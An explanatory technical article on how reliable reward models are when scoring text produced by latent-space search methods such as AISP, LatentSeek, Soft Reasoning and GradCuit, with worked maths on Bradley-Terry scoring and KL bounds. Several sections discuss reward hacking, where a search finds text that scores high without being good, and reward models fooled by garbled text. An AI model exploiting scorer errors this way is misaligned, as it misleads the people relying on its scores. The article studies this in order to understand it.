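# How reliable reward models are on text found by latent-space search

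## What are reward models, and what is latent-space search?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, where a higher number should mean a better answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and, after training, to pick the best of several answers to show the user.

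Latent-space search happens at that later stage. A language model computes with long lists of numbers before it produces any words. A latent-space search changes some of those numbers, has the model write an answer using the changed numbers, scores the answer, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The search usually leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged.

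Most reward models are trained on answers that people or language models wrote in the normal way. Latent-space search produces answers differently and favours whichever ones score highest. When a reward model supplies the scores, they may therefore not track quality as well on this text.

### From a prompt to a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard account (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), the probability of a whole text is the product of next-token probabilities, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. A model therefore writes an answer one token at a time, adding each chosen token to the text before it runs again.

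Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers transforms that vector step by step. The vector at a given token position inside the network is a hidden state. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, use "latent space" for the whole family of spaces in which these vectors live, so that a text corresponds to a path through it. The last hidden state has a special role, because the next token depends on it directly. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, call it the pre-logit. The output layer turns the pre-logit z into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

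P(token i) = exp(wᵢ·z + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the output layer's weights for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model is given a prompt that Lambert uses, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and only three tokens can follow "the goldfish was". If "bold" scores 2, "cold" scores 1 and "old" scores 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose we then add a small vector to the pre-logit that raises the score of "cold" by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. "Cold" rises to 59% and "bold" drops to 36%. The prompt and the weights are the same, but the poem will probably continue differently because every later token depends on this one.

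The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model that writes the answers. Ordinary sampling means drawing tokens from the policy's unmodified probabilities.

### How a reward model learns

A reward model usually starts as a language model too. Lambert describes the common design, in which developers attach a small linear layer that converts the hidden state at the last token into one number. The reward model therefore has its own hidden states, but it receives only the prompt and the finished text, not the policy's hidden states.

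According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, the preferences can come from human rankings or from automated sources, such as known correct answers and the judgments of other language models. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that rejected answers may come from the same policy as the preferred ones, an earlier version of it, human writers, or a generator built to produce hard cases. The source of the rejected answers limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is plainly bad, the reward model may learn to prefer tidy formatting but learn little about subtle falsehoods.

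To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 2, the model gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance, and with a gap of 4, about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded preference. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind, and the weights move much further in the second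 case.

This calculation uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. More generally, Zhao proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. A score of −2 does not by itself mean the answer is bad, and a 5 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 5 on another.

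Raw reward-model scores carry little information on their own, as experiments by Kanai and colleagues show. On one set of prompts, with a reward model named UltraRM, their search averaged −1.39 and a simpler method averaged −2.38. With the same policy and prompts but a second reward model, Eurus, the averages were −6.17 and −6.42. The search scored higher than the simpler method under both reward models. The minus signs and the lower Eurus figures have no meaning. A rule such as "accept any answer that scores above zero" has no basis in the training.

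A higher score has a fairly narrow meaning. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that the higher-scoring of two answers to a prompt is more likely to be the one the raters would have preferred. This holds only to the extent that the model has learned their preferences correctly. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the first, but the label doesn't show how much weight the rater put on caution and how much on brevity, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers. The reward model has to infer an explanation from many such choices, and more than one explanation will fit.

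### Drawing many answers, or changing how the policy writes them

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model on a finished policy. It draws N answers by ordinary sampling, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that the procedure does not change the policy, and notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chatbots.

Latent-space search has a different object of choice. *GradCuit* (2026) states the aim formally, following an earlier method named LatentSeek:

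z* = argmax over z of E[R(x, c)], with x drawn from π(x | z, c)

In this formula, c is the prompt, x the text, π the policy, R the score, and z the internal vectors that the search can change. The search aims to find the vectors whose decoded text has the highest expected score. Practical methods only approximate this, some by following gradients and others by trial and error.

Kanai and colleagues ran both procedures with the same budget of 1,024 scored answers per prompt. For the goldfish poem, Best-of-N would draw 1,024 poems and return the one with the highest score. No poem's score affects how the policy writes the others. Their latent-space search starts with 32 poems. While the policy writes each one, the program adds random noise to the pre-logit at every position and takes the token with the highest logit. The reward model then scores the 32 poems. The program averages the noise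 vectors, giving more weight to those behind high-scoring poems and penalising drift far from the unmodified policy. It centres the next round of noise on that average. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring poem from any round.

Both procedures end by picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 texts. Best-of-N uses the reward model only for this choice. The search also uses the scores from each round to shape the texts in the next, so an error in the reward model can steer the search towards poems that trigger the same error. By the last round, the poems come from a computation that would never occur in ordinary use of the policy.

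Text found by latent-space search can still resemble ordinary samples. Kanai and colleagues found that the added vector changed the top-ranked token at only about 10% of positions in the early rounds, and at more positions later. How far the text departs from ordinary samples should be measured for each method.

A latent-space search does not need a reward model either. Scorer is the general term for whatever rates the candidates. For example, *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) describes a search whose scorer is the policy's own confidence in its predictions.

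### What "out of support" means

The support of a probability distribution is, roughly, the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. The exponential in the softmax formula is never zero, so the policy gives some probability to every token at every step, and so to every finite string of tokens, including gibberish. Text found by latent-space search is therefore almost always within the policy's support.

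Zhao makes the same observation and adds that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. This is normal even for unremarkable answers. If each of 128 tokens had a probability of one in ten, the whole answer would have a probability of 1 in 10¹²⁸. Many systems, however, truncate the distribution before sampling, for instance by keeping only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and setting the rest to zero. This makes some strings impossible, so a search might return a text that the truncated sampler could never produce, even though the full softmax allows it.

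It is useful to call an answer out of support when the reward model's training data contains too few similar comparisons to determine what the answer's score should be, with similarity being a matter of degree. Requiring an exact match in the training data would put almost every new answer out of support.

Suppose we train the same reward model twice on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The two copies should roughly agree where the data determines the score, but they may differ widely elsewhere because each extrapolates in its own way. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use this kind of disagreement as a practical measure of unfamiliarity. An out-of-support score can still be right, and an out-of-support answer can be excellent, but the training comparisons provide no evidence that the score is right.

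### Fluent, likely and familiar

Discussions of strange model output tend to run together three properties. A text is fluent if a competent reader finds it well formed and easy to follow. It is likely if the policy gives it a high probability for its length. It is familiar if the reward model's training data covers text like it. Some invented answers to the goldfish prompt show how these separate:

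| Answer | Fluent? | Likely under the policy? | Familiar to the reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rhyming verses about a cheerful fish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One line repeated forty times | No | Often, once the loop has begun | Only if the training data contained such loops |
| A polished ode in Chaucer's English | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A garbled poem, like many rejected answers in the training data | No | No | Yes |

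Several earlier papers bear on the second row. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that language models gave high probability to repetition loops, and that human writing was less probable per token than the output of beam search, a procedure that searches for high-probability text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, and the most probable text was repetitive or nonsensical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers the explanation that good text tends to carry about as much information as the model's output does on average, which puts it well below maximum probability. These papers all concern older models, and current ones may loop less, but the results still establish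 that likelihood and fluency are different.

As the last row shows, a text can be familiar to a reward model and still be bad. If raters rejected hundreds of garbled answers, the training data gives the reward model good evidence for scoring the next one low. The danger is garbling of a kind that the training data did not cover. Bukharin and colleagues found that several leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text inserted in the middle. They attributed such failures to the limited range of human-annotated examples. A simple fluency check would have helped with these answers, because a reader would spot their faults at once, but it would not catch a fluent, confident answer whose mistake lies in a kind of content that the reward model never learned to compare.

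### Why a preference score is a weak check

The central question is whether the highest-scoring candidate from a latent-space search is also better than an ordinary sample, where "better" means more correct or preferred by people on reflection. It may not be, for two reasons. The candidate may be out of support, in which case its score is a guess. The search also selects for high scores, so it tends to collect guesses that are too high, which is one route to overoptimisation. Few experiments have tested reward models directly on latent-search output, so much of the evidence on either side comes from related work.

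The doubt would matter far less with an exact answer checker. If the question is 17 × 24, a checker that compares the final number with 408 returns the same verdict on that number even if the wording is odd or a search altered the policy's hidden states. The checker can accept bad reasoning that ends in the right number, but a search cannot get a wrong number accepted by phrasing it more appealingly. A preference model's verdict is a learned estimate from the text, and a search can exploit any mistake in that estimate.

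Exact checkers are often unavailable, though. The goldfish poem, for example, has no answer key. Lambert presents two models' versions and asks how anyone would decide which is better. Even in mathematics, a user who already had the answer would not need to ask. *LatentWeave* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, makes the usual compromise. It uses known correct answers only while collecting data in advance. During evaluation, it relies on a verifier, a scorer that estimates whether an answer is right.

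## How do latent-search methods produce their candidates?

Latent-space search methods differ in which vectors they change, how they score the resulting texts and how they use the scores. One method scores about a thousand texts per prompt, while others usually score only a handful. In some methods, the policy reworks the whole answer after each change, while another can leave neighbouring words that no longer fit together. These choices affect how unusual the scored texts are.

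In most of the methods, the policy scores its own answers. The exception is AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits), which Kanai and colleagues ran for 32 rounds of 32 texts. It scores texts with an ordinary reward model trained on preferences, so it bears most directly on whether such scores can be trusted.

### AISP: noise weighted by reward

AISP uses the mathematics of model predictive path integral control, a technique engineers have applied to autonomous driving. The controller simulates many random sequences of commands and averages them, giving more weight to sequences that had better outcomes. In AISP, the commands are vectors added to the pre-logits, and the outcome is the reward model's score for the finished text.

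As in the goldfish example, in each round the program adds noise to the pre-logits, scores the finished texts and centres the next round's noise on a weighted average. The noise is Gaussian (a bell curve in each dimension). For each text, the program draws a separate noise vector for every token position, up to the experiments' limit of 128 tokens. The mean at position t is a vector uₜ, which is zero in the first round, and the variance is a fixed number σ².

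The policy always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). The noise is therefore the only source of randomness, so each set of noise vectors produces exactly one text, and searching over noise amounts to searching over texts. Kanai and colleagues also tried sampling tokens and found that it made the search worse.

The weights in the average come from this formula:

weight of text i ∝ exp( rᵢ/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) · Σₜ uₜ·vₜ )

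Here rᵢ is the text's reward, vₜ is the noise it received at position t, and ∝ means that the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number λ controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards. The second term penalises noise that points further in the direction the search has already taken, and α controls how strongly it does so.

Suppose a round has only three goldfish poems and the pre-logits have only two dimensions. In the first round the means are zero, so the penalty vanishes. We set λ to 0.3, a value that Kanai and colleagues used, and invent the rest:

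| Poem | Noise at one position | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.4) | −2.0 | 3.5% |
| B | (−0.2, 0.6) | −1.4 | 26.0% |
| C | (0.4, 1.0) | −1.1 | 70.5% |

To get the weights, we divide each poem's distance from the best reward by λ and take the exponential. Poem A trails by 0.9, which gives exp(−3), or about 0.05. Poem B trails by 0.3, which gives exp(−1), or about 0.37. Poem C gets exp(0), which is 1. Dividing each number by their total, 1.42, gives the weights in the table. The new mean at this position is then:

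0.035 × (0.8, −0.4) + 0.260 × (−0.2, 0.6) + 0.705 × (0.4, 1.0) ≈ (0.26, 0.85)

An unweighted average would have been (0.33, 0.40). In the next round, the noise at this position scatters around (0.26, 0.85), so most poems get a push similar to poem C's.

The program applies poem C's weight to its noise at every token, even if a single line earned the reward. The real search also sets far more numbers than the example. Pre-logits in Llama 3 8B, one of the policies in the experiments, have 4,096 dimensions, so 128 positions involve about 524,000 numbers, while each round supplies only 32 scores. Much of what carries over must be noise that happened to accompany a good score. The mean for position 20 also carries over even if different words now come before it. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian does not fully capture how positions depend on one another.

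Only differences between rewards affect the weights, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect, but the scale of its scores does. UltraRM and Eurus score on different scales, so the paper uses λ between 0.3 and 0.7 for UltraRM and between 60 and 480 for Eurus. The paper says that UltraRM did the final scoring, so the averages near −6 for the Eurus runs do not show Eurus's scale.

### How AISP turns into Best-of-N

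Lowering λ concentrates the weight on the best text. With λ at 3, the three poems would get 28%, 34% and 38% of the weight. With λ at 0.05, poem C would get more than 99%. As λ approaches zero, the best text gets all the weight, and the new mean becomes exactly the noise that produced it. Greedy decoding with that noise produces the same text again.

Kanai and colleagues state a theorem that AISP with a single round becomes Best-of-N as λ approaches zero. The N candidates still come from greedy decoding with noise rather than ordinary sampling, but they found that both kinds of candidate reached similar rewards under plain Best-of-N. AISP's later rounds therefore set it apart, and these need a moderate λ. In their tests with a small λ, the average reward of the texts did not rise from round to round.

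### The penalty on drift

Formally, AISP looks for a noise distribution Q that maximises

E[r] − λ · KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is a reference distribution, namely noise with a mean of zero. The KL divergence measures how far Q departs from P. For two Gaussians with the same variance it equals Σₜ ‖uₜ‖² / (2σ²), so it grows with the squared length of the mean vectors. In the worked example, with σ² at 0.5, the new mean has a KL divergence of about 0.78 at that one position. Only the length of the vector counts. A long vector that leaves every top token unchanged incurs a large penalty, while a short one that tips a close choice towards a bad word incurs hardly any.

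Kanai and colleagues present the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, in which a text earns a high score without being good. In practice they relax it. A larger λ would strengthen the penalty but can make the calculation numerically unstable, so they move the reference mean from zero to α times the current mean, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the penalty applies in full. As α approaches 1, the reference moves with the search, so a new round incurs almost no penalty for the distance covered in earlier rounds.

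The value of α was chosen by testing several values on ten training prompts and keeping whichever gave the highest reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.999 to 0.99999. At 0.9999, the penalty term in the weight formula has one ten-thousandth of its full strength, and even at 0.99, the lowest value in that comparison, it has only one hundredth. The penalty is meant to give up some reward for safety, so tuning α for reward alone tends to weaken it.

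The weakened penalty still has some effect, because it adds up products over hundreds of thousands of numbers. Kanai and colleagues estimated how far the search moved the policy's token probabilities, using one text for each of 100 prompts:

| λ | α | KL divergence from the unmodified policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |

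The top row shows the settings that the authors chose for this policy, reward model and dataset. Lowering α cut the drift by about four-fifths but also lowered the reward. Raising λ to 1 cut the drift almost as much without lowering the reward. On these prompts, most of the drift under the chosen settings therefore didn't improve even the reward model's own score. The authors missed the better option because they tried no λ above 0.7 for this reward model.

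### LatentSeek: rewriting the opening of an answer

AISP makes random changes and averages the promising ones. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentSeek, which calculates a direction for each change, and tests it on mathematics problems. The policy first writes a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning toward an answer. LatentSeek stores the pre-logits that produced the opening, typically the first 20% of the tokens, and starts the search from them. In each iteration it adjusts the stored vectors, decodes each one into a token, has the policy write the rest from this new opening, and scores the whole text. It stops when the score passes a threshold or after ten updates.

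The adjustment at position t is

new zₜ = zₜ + η · R · ∇ log P(xₜ | zₜ)

where R is the score of the whole text, xₜ is the token at that position, and η is the step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the token's log-probability rises fastest. This is a policy gradient, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. It makes a choice more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one.

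LatentSeek's scores run from −1 to 0, so an update can only lower the probability of each token the policy has just written in the opening. Li and colleagues point out that, under greedy decoding, a positive score would only reinforce the current tokens and hinder exploration.

In the earlier example, "bold" has a probability of 67%, "cold" 24% and "old" 9%. After a score of −1, the update moves the pre-logit away from the output weights for "bold" and towards those for "cold" and, less strongly, "old". After enough such steps, another word becomes the most probable. The calculation doesn't show that "bold" caused the low score or that its replacement will score higher. The program has to decode and score a new text to find out.

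LatentSeek also treats the stored vectors as independent of one another. Normally, each pre-logit depends on all the tokens before it, but LatentSeek decodes the second token from its stored vector even if the first token has just changed. Suppose a solution opens with "First we multiply" and an update turns "First" into "Let". The second vector still reflects a sentence that began with "First", so the opening may become "Let we multiply". AISP avoids this fault because the policy recomputes each pre-logit from the tokens it has written, and the program adds the noise afterward.

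Li and colleagues give two reasons for treating the vectors as independent. First, they argue that if later vectors depended on earlier ones, the optimisation would concentrate on the first token, since everything else follows from it, and would explore less. Second, they draw an analogy with multi-prover interactive proofs, a model from theoretical computer science in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another, and can settle extremely hard problems with their help. They offer this only as a heuristic, because the theory does not address whether gradient updates can reach the right tokens. The analogy also gives little reason to trust reward models, because the verifier in these proofs must usually reject false claims whatever the provers send it, and reward models offer no such guarantee.

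Independence also helps explain why the authors limit the search to the opening, since each additional vector they edit is another place where neighbouring tokens may clash. They want enough vectors to explore with, but warn that excessive changes "can compromise the reliability of the reward function", especially when the decoded tokens make little sense together.

For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they edited between 5% and 20% of the tokens. They also tried fractions from 10% to 80%. Most models did best at 20% or less, and accuracy fell quickly above that for the smallest, while a 14-billion-parameter model peaked at about 60%. This test fits the warning but cannot confirm it, because final accuracy does not show whether the scorer misjudged garbled text or a garbled opening led the policy to worse answers.

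LatentSeek uses the policy itself as the scorer. Using four prompts, the policy checks the final answer (weight 1), the understanding of the problem (1), the calculations (2), and whether the text reaches a clear answer (2). A clear answer therefore counts twice as much as a correct one. If the program rescales the total evenly to the range from −1 to 0, an answer that fails only the correctness check gets about −0.17, close to the maximum. Li and colleagues also tried a trained reward model as the scorer, but the results were weaker.

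LatentSeek's search is usually short, averaging about one update per problem on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. Its optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that the first is practically the same size whether the score is −0.2 or −1. With so few updates, the score mainly determines when the search stops. LatentSeek's scorer therefore has far fewer chances to make a mistake than AISP's does with 1,024 texts, although each LatentSeek text may be odder.

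### Soft Reasoning: one altered starting vector

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes only one vector. The method takes the embedding of the policy's most probable first token, which is the vector that represents the token as input to the network. It adds Gaussian noise to this embedding and places the result at the end of the prompt, as if it were a new token. The policy then decodes greedily. The altered vector matches no real word, but the policy computes every later token from both the vector and the text so far, so the output can still be coherent.

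The program then scores a batch of these candidate answers. The policy takes the whole batch as input and generates a new answer. The program gives each candidate 1 point if it agrees with the new answer and 0 otherwise, then adds a coherence score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens.

Zhu and colleagues say that the coherence score only breaks ties between candidates with the same verdict, but their formula as printed does not guarantee this. A 100-token answer has a coherence score of −10.5 if each token has a probability of 90%, and −22.3 if each has a probability of 80%. The single point for agreement cannot make up that difference. Unless the program rescales the coherence score, the search could rank a short, predictable answer that the verifier rejects above a longer one that it accepts.

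To choose the next vector, Soft Reasoning uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for problems in which each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried vector, this model predicts a score and an uncertainty, which is larger for vectors far from those already tried. The program looks for the vector with the highest expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

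Here f(x) is the unknown score of vector x, and f* is the best score so far. Suppose f* is 0.55. A vector with a predicted score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has almost no chance of beating it. A vector with a lower predicted score of 0.30 but a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of about 0.10, so the program tries that one. The method therefore favors vectors whose scores are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues account for verifier errors by increasing this uncertainty, which makes the search explore more.

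Bayesian optimisation works poorly above 20 or 30 dimensions, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The method therefore searches a space of about 50 dimensions and uses a random matrix to convert each point into a full-size embedding. In each iteration, it calculates the expected improvement of 5,000 random points without running the language model, then selects the best. It stops after four iterations, or earlier if the score changes by less than 0.01.

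The scoring formula does not penalise distance from the original embedding. Only the restriction to one position, the coherence score and the small number of iterations limit the search. When Zhu and colleagues optimised the embeddings of the first 20 tokens instead of one, a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.4% to 52.2%. This drop resembles LatentSeek's losses at high fractions, but it could also have happened because Bayesian optimisation becomes harder with every added vector.

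### GradCuit: changing the middle of the network

*GradCuit* describes a way to edit several vectors without LatentSeek's clashes between neighbouring tokens. The method ends the prompt with a fixed one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. Halfway through the network's layers, it adds an adjustable offset, initially zero, to the instruction's hidden states. The remaining layers process these altered states with the rest of the text, and the policy rewrites its whole answer after every update to the offset. The gradient for each state accounts for that state's effect on every token of the answer, whereas in LatentSeek it covers only the token at the same position.

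The policy again acts as the scorer, but it reads only the question and the final answer, so strange wording in the reasoning cannot directly affect the score. It gives 0 if it judges the answer correct and −1 otherwise. After a rejection, the program adjusts the offset to make the entire rejected answer less probable, and the policy writes another. The search ends when the scorer accepts an answer or after ten updates. Only this limit and a small step size restrain the offset, as there is no penalty on its length and no other regularisation.

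They also tested a version that moves the offset in random directions and uses the verifier only to decide when to stop. It did slightly worse than the full method but about as well as LatentSeek, so part of the benefit may come from trying again until the verifier accepts. To that extent, the method resembles Best-of-N with an early stop, and if the verifier accepts a wrong answer even once, the method returns it.

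Two related methods, RE-Control and the one in *Thinking on the Fly*, take their scores from the policy's internal computations instead of the finished text.

### Noise that no score guides

Some language models reason in vectors instead of words. They feed their last hidden state back in as the next input and write tokens only for the final answer. This leaves no token probabilities to sample from during the reasoning, so the same question always leads to the same chain of vectors. You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, tested two ways to get variety. One adds Gaussian noise to each vector in the chain:

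hₜ* = hₜ + εₜ, with εₜ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²

The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random part of the network's computation in each run. Both methods produce different chains and answers. Neither is a latent-space search by itself, because scores do not influence the noise. A search begins only when scores determine which unfinished chains to continue, which You and colleagues also tried.

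The noise settings were chosen by testing values of σ from 0.01 to 1.5 and dropout rates from 0 to 1, and keeping those with the highest coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts gave the right answer. A problem counts as covered even if the other 63 attempts are nonsense. Maximizing coverage makes sense if an exact checker will then pick out the right answer. It is riskier with a reward model, because each bad candidate is another chance for the model to give a wrong answer the highest score.

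*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes another method related to latent-space search. The policy writes several answers in parallel. At intervals, the program takes the latest final hidden state from each answer and calculates a vector to add to it. It chooses the vectors so that the hidden states span as large a volume as possible. For two answers, this volume is the area of the parallelogram formed by their hidden states. The program adds the same vectors to the hidden states of later tokens until it calculates new ones at the next interval.

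Longer vectors can always span more volume, so the method needs a cap on their length. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues prove that the best solution always uses the full length allowed, and they warn that generation can collapse if the cap is too high. The method doesn't use rewards to choose the vectors, so it only widens the pool of candidates for Best-of-N.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the program changes | What scores the candidates | How the score affects the search | What restrains the search |
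|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISP | The pre-logit at every position | A reward model | Weights the noise for the next round | A weak KL penalty and 32 rounds |
| LatentSeek | Stored pre-logits for the opening of the answer | The policy, using four checks | Pushes away from low-scoring tokens and signals when to stop | A short opening and at most 10 updates |
| Soft Reasoning | One input embedding | Agreement with the policy's fresh answer, plus token probabilities | Helps predict which embedding to try next | One position and at most 4 iterations |
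| GradCuit | Hidden states of a fixed sentence, halfway through the network | The policy, reading only the final answer | Pushes away from rejected answers and signals when to stop | A small step size and at most 10 updates |
| Noise or dropout in latent reasoning | The vectors in the chain of reasoning, or the network that computes them | Any scorer, once the pool exists | None while the noise is added | A noise level tuned for coverage |
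| Riemannian steering | Final hidden states of parallel answers | Any scorer, once the pool exists | None | A cap on vector length |

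## How does the resulting text differ from ordinary samples?

A reward model that reads only text never receives the perturbation. If AISP adds noise at every position and the policy writes a poem that ordinary sampling also produces word for word, both copies get the same score because the reward model's input is the same. Altering hidden states can therefore mislead the reward model only by changing which texts it scores.

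A reward model's reliability on text found by search therefore depends on which strings the search can reach and how strongly it selects among them for high scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's error as its average squared error on answers drawn from the policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures how often the reward model misranks two such answers. A reward model can do well on either measure and still give very inaccurate scores to answers that the policy almost never produces. The danger depends on how much more often a search returns those answers than ordinary sampling would.

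### How far Best-of-N can move

Best-of-N can return only a string that appears among its N samples. If the policy generates a string with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is at most N × p, so Best-of-N can't make any string more than N times as likely. Sriraman and Block use this bound in their proofs. Suppose the reward model gives absurdly high scores to a group of answers with a combined probability of one in a million. With N = 1,024, Best-of-N returns one of them at most about once in a thousand runs.

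The KL divergence replaces this worst case with an average. It is the mean of ln(q/p) over the texts that a method returns, where q is a text's probability under the method and p its probability under the policy. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. For Best-of-N:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the policy is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,024. Let u be an answer's reward percentile under the policy, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. An ordinary sample's u is uniformly distributed, while the best of N samples has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under that density, or ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] = −1/N, this equals ln N − (N − 1)/N.

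*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In one example, a policy has two equally likely answers, one with a higher reward. As N grows, Best-of-N returns the higher-reward answer almost every time, but this only doubles that answer's probability. The KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

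The formula is nearly exact for long answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true value by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If no goldfish poem has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1,024 is at most about 0.002 nats.

### How far AISP's noise moves

AISP has no such cap, because every round draws from a new distribution. Its KL penalty, Σₜ ‖uₜ‖² / (2σ²), compares two distributions of noise. If σ² = 0.5, the value Kanai and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and the mean vector uₜ has length 1 at each of 128 positions, the KL is 128 nats, more than 20 times the limit for Best-of-N.

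A length of 1 is modest compared with what noise alone can produce. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's pre-logits, the plain average of 32 noise vectors has a squared length of about 0.5 × 4,096 / 32 = 64, or a length of 8. If all 32 poems in the first round earned the same reward, the KL would already be about 8,200 nats, with no contribution from the scores. A second run with fresh noise would give an average of similar length in an unrelated direction.

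Most of that distance is lost in decoding. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, if the same procedure processes draws from two distributions, the KL between the outputs cannot exceed the KL between the inputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this inequality to derive the Best-of-N bound and notes that the KL stays the same when the procedure is one-to-one. In AISP the procedure is decoding, which turns each set of noise vectors into one text. It is far from one-to-one because countless sets produce the same text.

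Suppose that at one position in the poem, only one direction of the noise affects the word, and "cold" replaces "bold" when the noise in that direction exceeds 0.71, which is one standard deviation. Shifting the mean by 1 at right angles to this direction adds 1 nat to the noise KL but doesn't affect the poem. Shifting it by 1 along the direction also adds 1 nat, and raises the chance of "cold" from 16% to 66%. The KL between the word probabilities before and after this shift is only about 0.63 nats, because part of the shift moves the noise further past the threshold without changing the word.

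The noise KL also measures distance from zero-mean noise followed by greedy decoding, not from ordinary sampling. With very little noise, that procedure would produce the same poem nearly every time, while ordinary sampling would produce many different ones. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every token's logit and picking the token with the highest result would reproduce ordinary sampling exactly. AISP instead adds Gaussian noise before the output layer, so the logits of tokens with similar output weights rise and fall together. A text can therefore be common under AISP's zero-mean noise and rare under ordinary sampling, or the reverse.

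### An estimate on the text itself

At its chosen settings, AISP has a KL divergence of 90.6 nats from the unmodified policy, estimated on text. Other settings that Kanai and colleagues compared gave values from about 3 to 141 nats, and the setting with the smallest value also earned the lowest reward.

For each prompt, they added the final mean vectors to the pre-logits and drew one text by softmax sampling. They then compared the text's probability with and without the vectors. This procedure omits AISP's noise, greedy decoding and final choice among 1,024 candidates, so the 90.6 figure applies to text closely related to AISP's output, not to the texts AISP returns.

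A KL of 90.6 nats is much larger than 5.9, but over 128 tokens it is only 0.71 nats per token. At that rate, adding the vectors roughly doubles the probability of a typical chosen token, which a reader might not notice at any single word. KL also rises when a method narrows the range of outputs, even if the outputs are ordinary. For example, suppose a program always returns the same ordinary sample of 128 tokens, each with a surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) of 1 nat. Its KL would be 128 nats, though the text would be normal.

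Best-of-N can make a misjudged answer at most 1,024 times likelier. For a search that reaches 90.6 nats, the corresponding average factor has 40 digits, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary samples puts no useful limit on how often the search could find the model's mistakes. Experiments are needed to show whether it does find them.

### How many tokens change

The figure of 10% changed tokens in AISP's early rounds measures only how often the added vector changed the policy's top-ranked token when the preceding text was held fixed. Kanai and colleagues took a text that AISP had generated and, at each position, ran the policy on the preceding tokens with and without the vector. In a text of 128 tokens, 10% is about 13 positions. Even in later rounds, when the mean vectors had grown large, many positions kept their top token. They conclude that AISP seems to preserve much of the policy's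 local behaviour.

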